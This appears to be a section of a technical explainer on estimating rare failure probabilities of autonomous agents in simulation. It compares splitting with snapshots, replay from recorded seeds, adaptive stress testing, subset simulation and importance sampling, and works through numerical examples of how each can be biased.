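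### Why splitting doesn't need repeatable runs

The proof that splitting is unbiased doesn't require the same seed to give the same run twice. Thread timing can count as another random input, like the wind, and h(x), the chance of failure from state x, then averages over it.

Suppose a run always crosses the next level with 80 of 1,000 seeds, never with 880, and half the time with the other 40, depending on thread timing. Then 4% of the seeds are flaky, but the clones still measure the overall chance of crossing, which is (80 + 20)/1,000 = 0.1. With six levels like this, the estimate averages 10⁻⁶, the true probability.

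Trying to clean up the flaky runs would bias the estimate. Amini and colleagues compare a search that runs each test once with one that runs it ten times and keeps the worst result. Keeping the worst result is sensible for finding failures, but here it would count nearly all of the 40 flaky seeds as crossings. This would raise the estimated chance of crossing to 0.12 and make the final estimate three times too high. Dropping the flaky seeds would lower the estimated chance to 80/960 and make the final estimate three times too low. The tester should run each clone once and use that result.

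The variation is harmless only if the timing after a restore is independent of what happened before it and varies as it would in an uninterrupted episode. Small changes in the order in which numbers are added normally meet both conditions. Much like a missing warm start, they change which clones fail, but about the same number fail.

A slow computer can break the first condition. Suppose 10% of the machines in a cluster are overloaded, and a run crosses each of six levels with probability 0.3 on an overloaded machine and 0.1 on a healthy one.

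| Where the runs take place | Result |
|---|---|
| Healthy machines only | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Each episode stays on one machine, chosen at random | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Every continuation goes to a new machine, chosen at random | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The state of the machine acts like the hidden fault in the earlier example, and moving a clone to another machine redraws it. Estimates from plain Monte Carlo and splitting would then differ by a factor of 25, even with perfect snapshots. The tester wants neither estimate, because the real car doesn't run on the cluster.

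### When clones change the load

Splitting itself adds load, because a tester with 1,000 runs per stage will want to run many of them at once. Chance and colleagues mention running several copies of the simulator as one way to create load for their experiments. The tester would therefore recreate the conditions in which CARLA's cars began to vary.

If the extra load raises the chance of crossing each level from 0.10 to 0.13, the estimate after six levels becomes 0.13⁶, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly five times the correct 10⁻⁶. Running more clones at once could increase the error.

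The load also falls within a stage as runs end, so a clone's chance of crossing depends on how many others are still running, and therefore on what happened to them. The proof no longer applies, because it assumes that each continuation depends only on its own state and random inputs.

A tester can check for this before the main experiment by measuring how often runs reach a moderate level, first with one copy of the simulator on the machine and then with as many as the experiment will use. Distinguishing a rate of 0.10 from one of 0.13 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,800 runs in each group. If the rates differ, the tester should run fewer copies at a time or give each copy its own processor cores.

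It's better to remove the dependence on the clock. With fixed steps and synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the agent before advancing, so a busy computer mostly just makes the run take longer. But this can also remove the agent's real processing delay. If a car's neural network needs 50 milliseconds to process an image, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels a metre before it can react. In a simulator that pauses during processing, the car doesn't travel that metre. To include the delay, the tester can measure delays on the car's own computer, use the clone's random numbers to pick one for each image, and apply it in simulated time. The delay then varies as it does on the road, regardless of the load on the test machine.

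Agents that call a language model need the same check. A thousand clones sending requests to one server will change how it batches them and slow its replies. If the agent's requests time out after 30 seconds, heavy load can cause failures that a single agent would never have.

### Variation that isn't part of the model

Some variation comes from bugs. In one run of the flakiest scenario in Osikowicz and colleagues' 2025 study, the tested car drove straight through a street barrier. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. The other 39 showed unstable control or ordinary differences in driving. Amini and colleagues argue that testers should keep such runs because they may reveal real faults.

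Splitting finds failures whatever their cause, so even a rare simulator glitch can dominate the estimate. If a glitch causes a collision in one episode in 10,000 and genuine collisions have probability 10⁻⁶, splitting will correctly estimate the buggy simulator's failure probability at about 10⁻⁴. The tester has to inspect the failures to tell the two kinds apart. With fixed effort, every failure in the last stage carries the same weight, so the tester can inspect a random sample and multiply the estimate by the share that are genuine. In this example only about 1% would be genuine, and a sample of 50 would probably contain none, so it is better to fix the bug.

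### What unrepeatable runs make harder

Even when the variation is harmless, testers can't recreate a suspicious failure from its seed, so the experiment should record the states and actions of each run as it happens. They also can't use the exact test of a snapshot, only the statistical one.

It helps to check first whether the simulator repeats its results. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. That would reveal flakiness as widespread as they found in CARLA, but if only three runs in 1,000 go wrong, there is a 41% chance that 300 runs will miss the problem.

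Timing variation is a much bigger problem for methods that return to a state by rerunning the episode, because the timing can change with each run. A complete snapshot preserves the effects of any variation before the branching point. In CARLA 0.9.15, nearly every scenario differed between runs within the first three observations, so a tester who reran an episode to return to a near-collision at 12 seconds could find the other car in a different lane.

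## Replaying an episode from the start instead of restoring it

Some simulators hide their state but let a tester start an episode and choose its random inputs. If such a simulator is repeatable, the inputs are enough to return to an earlier moment. For example, if a run received the seeds 17, 4 and 952 in its first three steps, restarting the simulator and supplying the same seeds in the same order leads to the same state. The list of seeds therefore identifies that state, even though the tester can't read it.

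With replay, the tester also does not have to work out what a complete snapshot must contain, because rerunning the early steps rebuilds timers, delayed signals and the agent's memory along with everything else. Replay requires more simulation, however, since every clone repeats the episode up to its branching point.

### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied a prototype as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state. Lee and colleagues built a simulator around it with one function to reset the encounter to its starting state, one to advance the simulation by a step using a given seed, and one to check whether the run has ended. The step function also returns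 the probability density of that step's random events, whether a failure has occurred, and a miss distance that measures how close the run has come to failure.

The seed sets the random generator at the start of each step. The simulator then draws that step's disturbances, such as a pilot's decision to turn. Seeds chosen uniformly at random produce disturbances with their normal probabilities.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The reward for each step of a run is the logarithm of that step's probability density. At the end, a failed run gets a fixed reward, and any other run gets a penalty proportional to its miss distance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

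The search method is a modified Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each point in the tree is a list of seeds, and each round works as follows.

1. Reset the simulator and begin with an empty list.
2. If the tree already contains the current list, either try a new random seed or reuse one tried there before. Among the old seeds, prefer those with high average rewards and those with few tries.
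3. On reaching a list that is not in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the run's total reward to update the averages along its path.

An ordinary tree search can try every possible move several times, but the modified version has billions of seeds to choose from, so it limits how many it tries at each point. In the aircraft study, the limit was about 0.5 × n^0.85 after n visits, or 25 seeds after 100 visits, so the search returned to promising seeds often enough to explore what followed them. The search also stores the best complete list of seeds separately, because the end of the best run usually comes from the random part, which the tree does not keep.

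Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 rounds for each. In 18 of the encounters, they found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Plain Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to an instruction. One pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, but was by then below the other aircraft instead of above it.

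With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of them revealed a problem with the messages that pairs of aircraft exchange to agree on which one climbs and which descends. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew on without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

### Why the search does not give a probability

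The search found failures in 18 of the 100 encounters. This is not a failure probability, because the encounters began from positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search steered 2,000 runs of each encounter towards one. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore describes the method as falsification, a search for conditions that make a system fail.

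The likelihood of the best path does not give the failure probability either. Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near collision. Densities are useful for comparing similar paths, but their values depend on the units of the disturbances, and the failure probability is a sum over all failing paths. Even with discrete events, the most likely path may contribute very little to that sum. If one failing path has probability 10⁻⁹ and a million others have probability 10⁻¹² each, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times that of the most likely path.

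The share of successful runs depends on the search, as a later use of the same tree search shows. In *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026) used seeds to choose the voltage, current, temperature and duration of simulated stress tests on computer chips. The goal was to wear a chip enough to measure one kind of ageing without destroying it. The success rate rose from 20% in the first 500 of 5,000 rounds to over 54% in the last 500, because the search had learned which choices worked.

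The risk estimates for ACAS X came from separate simulations without such steering. Lee and colleagues reproduce figures from about six million encounters, in which the probability of a near collision was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ with the older system. That approach requires too much computation for much rarer failures, but splitting is an alternative that can use the same seed-controlled simulator.

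### Splitting with recorded seeds

To turn replay into splitting, the tester keeps the simulator's reset and step functions but drops the search for good seeds.

1. Start the episodes with random initial conditions and supply a new random seed at every step. Record all of these inputs.
2. When a run crosses the level, save its inputs up to and including the step that took it across.
3. After the stage ends, draw from the saved lists at random, with replacement.
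4. For each draw, reset the simulator, rerun the saved inputs, and check that the run crosses the level at the recorded step.
5. From the next step on, supply new random seeds until the run reaches the next level or ends.

The estimate is the product of the success fractions, as before. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the underlying mathematics. Let U = [U(0), …, U(T)] be the random inputs of an episode, X(t) the state they produce, g the score and b the level. The run first crosses at

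t* = min{t : g(X(t)) > b}.

The tester splits the inputs at that moment into U⁻, which the clone keeps, and U⁺, which it replaces. The state at t* depends only on U⁻, so every clone crosses the level at the same moment as its parent. If the inputs are independent over time, the tester draws the new U⁺ from its usual distribution. Otherwise, the draw has to take U⁻ into account, as with the linked wind gusts described earlier.

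Beck and Zuev consider it a disadvantage that clones must keep their parent's model parameters, such as the strength of a motor. Lee and colleagues also held the starting positions fixed during each search. Estimating the overall failure probability requires drawing new values for each of the first N episodes and recording them so the clones can reuse them.

A recording of a one-minute run with 20 steps per second and a four-byte seed for each step takes up only 4.8 kilobytes. It also lets the tester branch at any step, not only at a level crossing, which suits adaptive splitting and methods that branch before the crossing.

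### What the simulator must allow

Replay requires repeatable runs and control of every random source at every step. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) state that, for a driving simulator, the tester's inputs must control all the randomness and the car's software must respond deterministically. The initial state and the history of inputs then determine the hidden state. An agent that makes random choices can also meet these requirements if its random number generator takes a seed at every step.

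Recording the simulator's input values works as well as recording the seeds that produced them. For example, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tests a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and describes each step by the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. Supplying the same values again replays the episode.

A simulator that accepts one seed at the start and no later changes is not enough, because the tester could repeat a whole episode but couldn't keep its first half and vary the second. Resetting must also clear everything left over from earlier episodes.

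Unlike adaptive stress testing, splitting doesn't use the probability of each step, but it does need a score during the run. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that computes an aircraft's route from a complete flight plan. Calling it with partial plans would have taken too much computation, so they evaluated each plan only at the end. A tester who does this can replay a failure from its seeds but has no intermediate score at which to branch.

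### The cost of replay

The running example has N trials at each of six levels and episodes of length T. If the levels are equally spaced in time, runs cross them at T/6, 2T/6 and so on up to T, and a trial in stage k branches at (k − 1)T/6.

If unsuccessful trials run to the time limit, a restored trial in stage k takes at most (7 − k)T/6. The six stages together cost at most

N × (T/6) × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 3.5NT.

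Replay adds the time before each branching point:

N × (T/6) × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.5NT.

The total is at most 6NT, equivalent to 6N full episodes. Successful trials stop when they reach their level, so the actual totals are slightly lower. If one trial in ten succeeds, they are 3.25NT for restoring and 5.75NT for replay.

In other tasks, every trial ends after one segment. In a platform game, for example, a character might either make the next jump or fall and end the episode. Each restored trial then takes T/6, so the full run takes NT with restoring. Replay still adds 2.5NT, for a total of 3.5NT.

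With N = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo needs the 18.5 million episodes calculated earlier. In the platform game, most of these episodes would end at the first jump, and their average length would be 0.185T.

| Method | Unsuccessful trials run to the time limit | Trials end after one segment |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting with restored snapshots | At most 3.5NT | NT |
| Splitting with replay | At most 6NT | 3.5NT |
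| Plain Monte Carlo, same error | 18,500NT | 3,400NT |

Even with replay, splitting needs about 3,100 times less computation than plain Monte Carlo in the first column and 980 times less in the second. These factors rely on the optimistic variance formula used earlier, but the true variance would have to be far larger than the formula gives to cancel the savings.

The extra computation that replay requires matters more when there are many branching points. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) notes that, for programs that may branch at each new piece of data, rerunning from the start makes computation grow with the square of the number of branching points instead of in proportion to it. In the platform game with K levels, replay takes (K + 1)/2 times as much computation as restoring, which is 3.5 times as much for six levels and 25.5 times as much for fifty.

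Replay also compares badly with restoring when the danger comes late. If every crossing falls in the last tenth of the episode, restoring takes at most 1.5NT, because the first stage takes NT and each of the other five takes at most 0.1NT. Replay can still take 6NT.

### Combining snapshots with short replays

A tester who can save some snapshots, but not one at every crossing, can replay from the nearest one. In the running example, suppose the tester saves snapshots only for the runs that cross level 3. Trials in stages 2 and 3 still replay from the start, stage 4 needs no replay, and stages 5 and 6 replay only what happened after level 3. The extra cost falls from 2.5NT to

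N × (T/6) × (0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 2) = NT.

This takes about 100 snapshots instead of the 500 needed to restore at every level. If the tester can instead save the state at regular intervals, twelve times per episode, the average replay is about T/24, which adds only 0.2NT over five stages.

Web agents already replay actions to return to an earlier page and try something else. The simplest method is to reset the site and repeat every action up to that page. *WebOperator* (2025) looks for a page along the way whose address reliably brings back the same state, and repeats only the actions after it. It does this in a separate browser tab and keeps the result only if the pages match the recorded ones.

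For agents based on language models, calling the model is often the most expensive part of a replay. A tester can avoid repeating these calls by recording the model's replies. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. During a replay, it supplies the recorded outputs for some calls and runs the rest live. The software is meant for checking whether a code change would have prevented a past failure, but splitting can use the same mechanism by supplying recorded replies up to the branching point and requesting new ones afterwards.

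The tester should still run the tools during the replay, unless a snapshot restores their effects. If an agent created a database, returning the recorded message "database created" doesn't recreate it. *AgentRewind* (2026) solves this for files by restoring a saved version, and takes the earlier model replies and tool results from a log. It makes its first real model call where the new attempt begins. Running programs need separate treatment, as with other file-based restores.

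Replay can be quick when it doesn't call the model. Dong and colleagues measured 14.2 seconds for rerunning an agent's commands. At that speed, 5,000 restarts would take about 20 hours, or 2% of the 1,000 hours that 6,000 ten-minute trials would take.

### When a replay drifts

A replay drifts if it leaves the recorded path before the branching point, for instance because of thread timing. It may then arrive below the level, or above it but in a different state. Replays in later stages are longer, so they are more likely to drift. If 10% of runs drift in each sixth of the episode, only 59% (0.9⁵) of the replays in stage 6 will reach the recorded state.

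Suppose that half of the runs that cross a level are steady and half are delicate. A delivery robot might approach a pedestrian slowly in the steady runs and swerve at the last moment in the delicate ones. Steady runs reach the next level with probability 0.05 and delicate runs with probability 0.15, so the correct average is 0.10. Steady runs always replay correctly, but half the replays of delicate runs drift to a safer state, from which the probability of reaching the next level is only 0.01.

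If the tester keeps the drifted runs, the estimated chance is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.065.

If the tester discards them and draws other recordings, it is

(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15)/0.75 = 0.083.

| What the tester does with drifted runs | Chance of reaching the next level | Final estimate after five such restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 0.065 | 12% of the true value |
| Discards them and draws other recordings | 0.083 | 40% of the true value |
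| Replays the same recording until it arrives correctly | 0.100 | Correct |

Discarding drifted runs gives too little weight to the kind of run that drifts easily. If that kind were instead the safer one, with the probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 swapped, discarding would give an estimate of 0.117, which is too high.

Replaying the same recording until it succeeds keeps the original weights and, in this example, takes 1.5 attempts per clone on average. It works only if the run can return to the recorded state and the tester can recognise that it has. If the tester gives up after a few attempts, they are discarding runs again.

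Debugging tools often discard replays that diverge from the recording. Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, stop a replay at the first call that does not match. This makes sense for examining one particular failure, but in splitting it would change which runs survive.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment in which agents operate simulated apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the recorded outputs, database changes and test results. All 41 runs with at most one login request matched, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more login requests did. Of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions, only 4 matched. A tester who discarded the mismatches would therefore have kept mostly short, simple runs.

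When Liu and Lu reset the random generator before every interaction, 68 of the 71 runs matched. This supports requiring control of the generator at each step. However, they used the same seed each time, which works for reproducing those recordings but not for continuing a clone.

Many of the mismatches were minor. Without the resets, 25 runs first differed in the expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu let them continue, 24 still ended with the recorded database changes and test result, though a strict text comparison would have rejected all 25. But ignoring the difference can cause problems, because the agent's saved context may contain a token that the replayed environment never issued.

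A replay can also pass every check and still be in the wrong state. One run with 20 logins passed under both methods, but the logins produced 20 different tokens in one replay and 20 copies of the same token in the other. Liu and Lu then added a logout, followed by a request that used the first token. The request failed in the replay with identical tokens because the logout had cancelled the token they shared. In the other replay, the first token still worked and could change a playlist. If the failure under test were an unauthorised change after logout, the two replays could lead to different estimates.

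For this reason, matching outputs are not enough to show that replay is safe. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call for researchers to measure how well restored runs agree with live ones, either step by step or in their distribution of outcomes. For splitting, the statistical test described for snapshots also works with replayed runs in place of restored ones.

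Even a low rate of drift can matter. If a tester replays 300 runs and none drifts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If all of that 1% would otherwise have reached the next level, keeping those runs could lower the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.09. If this happened at each of five restarts, the estimate would be 41% too low.

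## Estimates when an episode can only be run from start to finish

Replay works only if the tester can change the random inputs partway through an episode. Some simulators read all their inputs before the episode starts, for example from a file that lists the starting positions, the friction of the floor and every gust of wind. The tester can't branch such an episode but can change its inputs slightly and run it again from the start. In 2001, Au and Beck turned this idea into a form of splitting called subset simulation.

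### Altering whole episodes

Subset simulation treats the complete list of inputs as the thing to copy. With M episodes per stage, it works as follows.

1. Draw M lists of inputs from their normal distribution, run each episode in full, and record its highest score.
2. Keep the lists whose episodes reached the first level. Their share of the M is the first factor of the estimate.
3. Alter one of the kept lists slightly and run the new episode from start to finish. If it reaches the level, continue from the new list. If it doesn't, count the old list once more and continue from that.
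4. Repeat step 3, starting from every kept list, until there are M lists again.
5. Find the share that reached the next level, and go on until the last level. The estimate is the product of the shares.

The alterations in step 3 form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. The alterations must preserve the normal distribution of the inputs. One way is to pick a few gusts at random and draw them again. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, another way is to shift all of them a little:

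new input = ρ × old input + √(1 − ρ²) × new random number.

Au and Zhou point out in *Adaptive proposal length scale in Subset Simulation* that this rule leaves the tester only the correlation ρ to choose. A value near 1 gives episodes that usually stay above the level but differ little from their parents, while lowering ρ enough to make them very different means they usually fall below the level.

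Both kinds of alteration are reversible, which means a change from list A to list B is as common among ordinary episodes as a change from B to A. Refusing every change that would leave the region above the level therefore preserves the distribution inside that region. The kept lists already have this distribution, so the chain needs no warm-up period, as *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) notes.

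As with early branching, the tester must count the old list again after a refusal, because trying another parent instead would bias the estimate.

### What the simulator must allow

The tester must be able to set the inputs and know their distribution, but needs only one score per episode and no snapshots. This method suits the flight-planning software described earlier, which was too slow to score partway through a plan. It also suits simulators with deterministic dynamics. In the driving simulator with scripted traffic, every clone repeats its parent, but a slightly higher starting speed or shorter gap gives a new episode. The tester can also change a motor's strength between runs, whereas a clone has to keep its parent's.

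The tester needs inputs that can change a little at a time, or a list of seeds, some of which can stay the same while others change. A single seed for the whole episode is not enough, because changing it from 17 to 18 gives an unrelated episode, which is no more likely to come close to failure than any other.

### How correlated episodes widen the error

Altered episodes resemble their parents, so they provide less information than independent ones. Beck and Zuev measure this effect with a number γ, which is zero for independent episodes and about 3 when the tester has chosen the size of the alterations well. In each stage after the first, the variance of the estimate is 1 + γ times what independent episodes would give, or about four times when γ is about 3.

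In the running example, with p = 10⁻⁶, six levels and 1,000 episodes per stage, the first stage contributes 0.009 to the relative variance and each of the other five contributes 0.036. The total of 0.189 gives a relative error of 43%, compared with 23% for ideal splitting. This assumes that the errors of different stages are uncorrelated. If they were perfectly positively correlated, the relative error would be 104%.

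| Method | Episodes | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation, unrelated stage errors | 5,500 | 43% |
| Plain Monte Carlo, same error | 5.3 million | 43% |
| Subset simulation, fully related stage errors | 5,500 | 104% |
| Plain Monte Carlo, same error | 920,000 | 104% |

Subset simulation takes 5,500 full episodes because the 100 lists kept at each level count towards the 1,000 needed at the next. Even in the worse case, it takes less than one percent of the episodes that plain Monte Carlo needs.

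These figures don't account for failures of very different kinds, such as a missed pedestrian and a jammed brake, where small changes may never turn one kind into the other. Suppose 2% of the episodes above the first level are of the kind that leads to most failures. There is a 13% chance that none of 100 kept lists produces such an episode, and the later stages would then miss this kind of failure. Repeating the whole experiment with new starting episodes helps to reveal the problem.

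The usual version sets each level so that a fixed share of the scores, say a tenth, lies above it. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, notes that this slightly biases the estimate. Fixing the levels in advance avoids the bias if the tester also chooses which lists to alter by drawing them at random with replacement, for the same reason as in ordinary splitting.

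Walter mainly studies tied scores, which are common when the tester scores whole episodes. For example, a delivery robot might never come near a pedestrian in 90% of its episodes, which would then all get the lowest score. Some adaptive algorithms discard one run at a time and multiply the estimate by (N − 1)/N each time. In this example, Walter's formulas give a total factor for passing the lowest score of about 0.0001 if a replacement may tie with the run it replaces, and 0.41 if it must score higher. The correct factor is 0.1, which the tester can get by discarding all the tied runs together or by giving every run an extra random number that breaks ties.

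### When the tester controls only part of the noise

Subset simulation still works when the tester can set some inputs, such as the traffic, but not others, such as the noise in the car's sensors or the timing of its software. The score g(u, v) depends on the inputs u that the tester sets and the remaining inputs v. Each trial alters u slightly and runs an episode, in which the simulator itself draws a new v from its usual distribution. This draw is also a reversible change, so the pair (u, v) keeps the right distribution above the level without the tester needing to see v.

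The tester needs to keep the score from the accepted run. Rerunning a kept list and dropping it if the second score is too low would favour inputs that reach the level reliably over those that reach it by luck. This would make the estimate wrong in the same way as discarding replays that drift.

New episodes are refused more often when each must be run from the start. The earlier drone crosses each of six levels only if a strong gust arrives at the right moment, which has probability 0.1. In the last stage, every new episode must again have five strong gusts to stay above level 5.

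| Gusts among the first five that the tester can't set | Chance of staying above level 5 if the others stay the same | Runs per accepted episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |

If the tester can't set the third gust, the last three stages need about ten times as many runs. The total rises from roughly 6,000 episodes to 33,000, still far below the 18.5 million that plain Monte Carlo needs. If the tester can't set any of the gusts, a rerun is no more likely to reach level 5 than a new ordinary episode, so the gain over plain Monte Carlo disappears.

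### Two applications to driving

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied this kind of splitting to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator. They used Markov chain moves to change the parameters of whole traffic scenarios and gave each run a single score. About one run in 10,000 failed. The variance was up to ten times lower than with plain Monte Carlo for rare failures, but plain Monte Carlo was better for common ones.

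A tenfold reduction is modest, but it agrees with the theory at this probability, since the formulas above give a reduction of 6 to 23 times with four levels and 3,700 episodes. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a million runs to reach a relative error of 10% at this failure rate, so a tenfold reduction would save about 900,000 runs. The advantage grows as failures become rarer.

CARLA's variation between identical runs acts here like noise the tester can't control. It causes more refusals but doesn't invalidate the estimate, as long as the variation is independent of earlier runs. The 2019 study also notes that an agent that makes random choices has a random score.

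A newer method from Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) first learns from real traffic how often different scenarios occur. It then applies subset simulation with alterations that adapt during the experiment. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), 21 practitioners at a large car company assessed this and other research methods. They said their company already used similar techniques, but that the many inputs in a realistic scenario limited these techniques. Many of the company's scenarios also come from recorded drives, which its tools can't freely change.

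Lipkis and Agogino (2025), at NASA's Ames Research Center, use a Markov chain method to generate rare failures of autonomous systems outside driving and to estimate how likely each type of failure is.

### When the tester can only start episodes

If the simulator accepts no inputs at all, plain Monte Carlo remains. It can still give an upper bound when no episode fails. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

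(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶, the tester needs about three million episodes without a failure. For the agent to pass this test, p may need to be much lower than 10⁻⁶.

| True failure probability | Chance of no failure in 3 million episodes |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 22% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 74% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 97% |

The bound rises to 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. The tester should fix the number of episodes beforehand. Someone who plans for three million, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4.7 million gets two chances to pass. This raises the probability of wrongly passing an agent with p = 10⁻⁶ from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester changes the agent after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier episodes tested a different agent.

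The episodes must also be independent. If a repeatable simulator has only 1,000 seeds and the tester runs each 3,000 times, the three million runs give no more information than 1,000 episodes.

The running time and cost depend on the simulator. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the truck's sensors mismeasure that vehicle's position. Plain Monte Carlo found no collisions in 2,000 episodes, so the 95% upper bound on the collision probability is 0.15%. The episodes took 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, three million episodes would take about 39,000 hours, which is four and a half years on one machine or less than two days on a thousand. At the paper's price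 of $1.20 an hour, they would cost about $47,000.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶, measured directly in a simpler simulator from 1,028 failures in 707.2 million runs of one intersection scenario. The relative error is about 3%. Running this scenario and three others took three weeks on a computer cluster.

Near misses can also help estimate the probability of a crash, but using them requires assumptions. *PRISMA* (2023), a method for measuring the risk of traffic situations, records a continuous result for each run, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles. It fits a smooth distribution to these results and calculates the crash probability from it. This makes better use of each run when crashes are fairly common, but for very rare crashes the estimate depends mostly on the smoothing. If the smallest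 distance in 1,000 runs was one metre, a normal smoothing curve around that run with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the estimated crash probability. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, it adds 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times as much.

### Why importance sampling needs control too

Importance sampling might seem to avoid these limits because it never stops or copies a run. But its weights require control of the inputs. If the tester draws the inputs x from a density q(x) instead of the assumed model's density f(x), the estimate is

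(1/n) × the sum of f(x)/q(x) over the episodes that failed.

So the tester must be able to set x and must know both densities. Suppose a weak motor occurs in one episode in 1,000 and causes failure with probability 0.001, while other episodes practically never fail. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁶. If the tester gives half of 100,000 test episodes a weak motor, about 50 will fail. Each failure has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of 14%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 50 million episodes to reach the same relative error. If weak motors actually occurred in only one episode in 10,000, the estimate would be ten times too high.

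Only the altered inputs enter the weight. All other noise has the same distribution in both cases and cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to control it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) can therefore apply importance sampling to systems whose inner workings are hidden. In one of its examples, random forces disturb a pendulum. The tester chooses those forces and knows how likely they are, even though the controller is a black box. Garcia, Bermolen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model-Free Stochastic Simulations*, call importance sampling inapplicable when the dynamics are unknown, which is true of simulators that generate all their randomness themselves.

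Long episodes are difficult even with full control. If the tester shifts each of 1,000 normally distributed disturbances by a tenth of its standard deviation, the relative variance of the importance weights is about e¹⁰, or 22,000. With 100 disturbances, it would be only 1.7. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), a paper on testing driving software, notes that importance sampling with a learned density can fail to converge when simulations are long.

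As with the aircraft encounters, the share of failures in a search does not estimate p without the weights. Warner and colleagues also tested the truck with two search methods, running 300 episodes with each. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of its episodes. The second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused collisions in 3.1%. Both figures are far above the 0.15% bound from ordinary episodes. To estimate p from the second method's collisions, the tester would have to weight each one by the density of its noise in the assumed model divided by its density in the generative model. The generative model's density is hard to compute exactly.

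Counting the distinct failures doesn't give a probability either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a search that generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, because the others differed only in objects that didn't affect the tested car.

### Steering the agent back to a similar state

Go-Explore, an exploration method that Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, keeps a collection of promising states and returns to them to explore further. When the simulator can't restore a state, one version trains a separate policy to steer the agent back to a similar one. A tester could also use such a policy to reach a similar state, then hand control to the agent under test.

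Using a policy to steer runs to promising states can find failures much faster than starting afresh. In simple random-walk models, Garcia and colleagues proved that restarting unpromising runs from better positions can exponentially increase the chance of reaching a distant state. But the tester then measures the chance of failure from the states the steering policy reaches, which may differ from those the agent reaches on its own.

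Suppose that, of the ordinary runs that reach a level, 90% arrive slowly and have a 2% chance of reaching the next one, while 10% arrive at speed and have an 82% chance. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. If the steering policy arrives slowly 99% of the time, the measured chance is only 0.028. The tester could correct this by weighting the slow arrivals by 0.9/0.99 and the fast ones by 0.1/0.01, but this requires knowing what share of ordinary runs arrive each way. The tester can measure that share with plain Monte Carlo for the first level or two, but not for levels that ordinary runs almost never reach.

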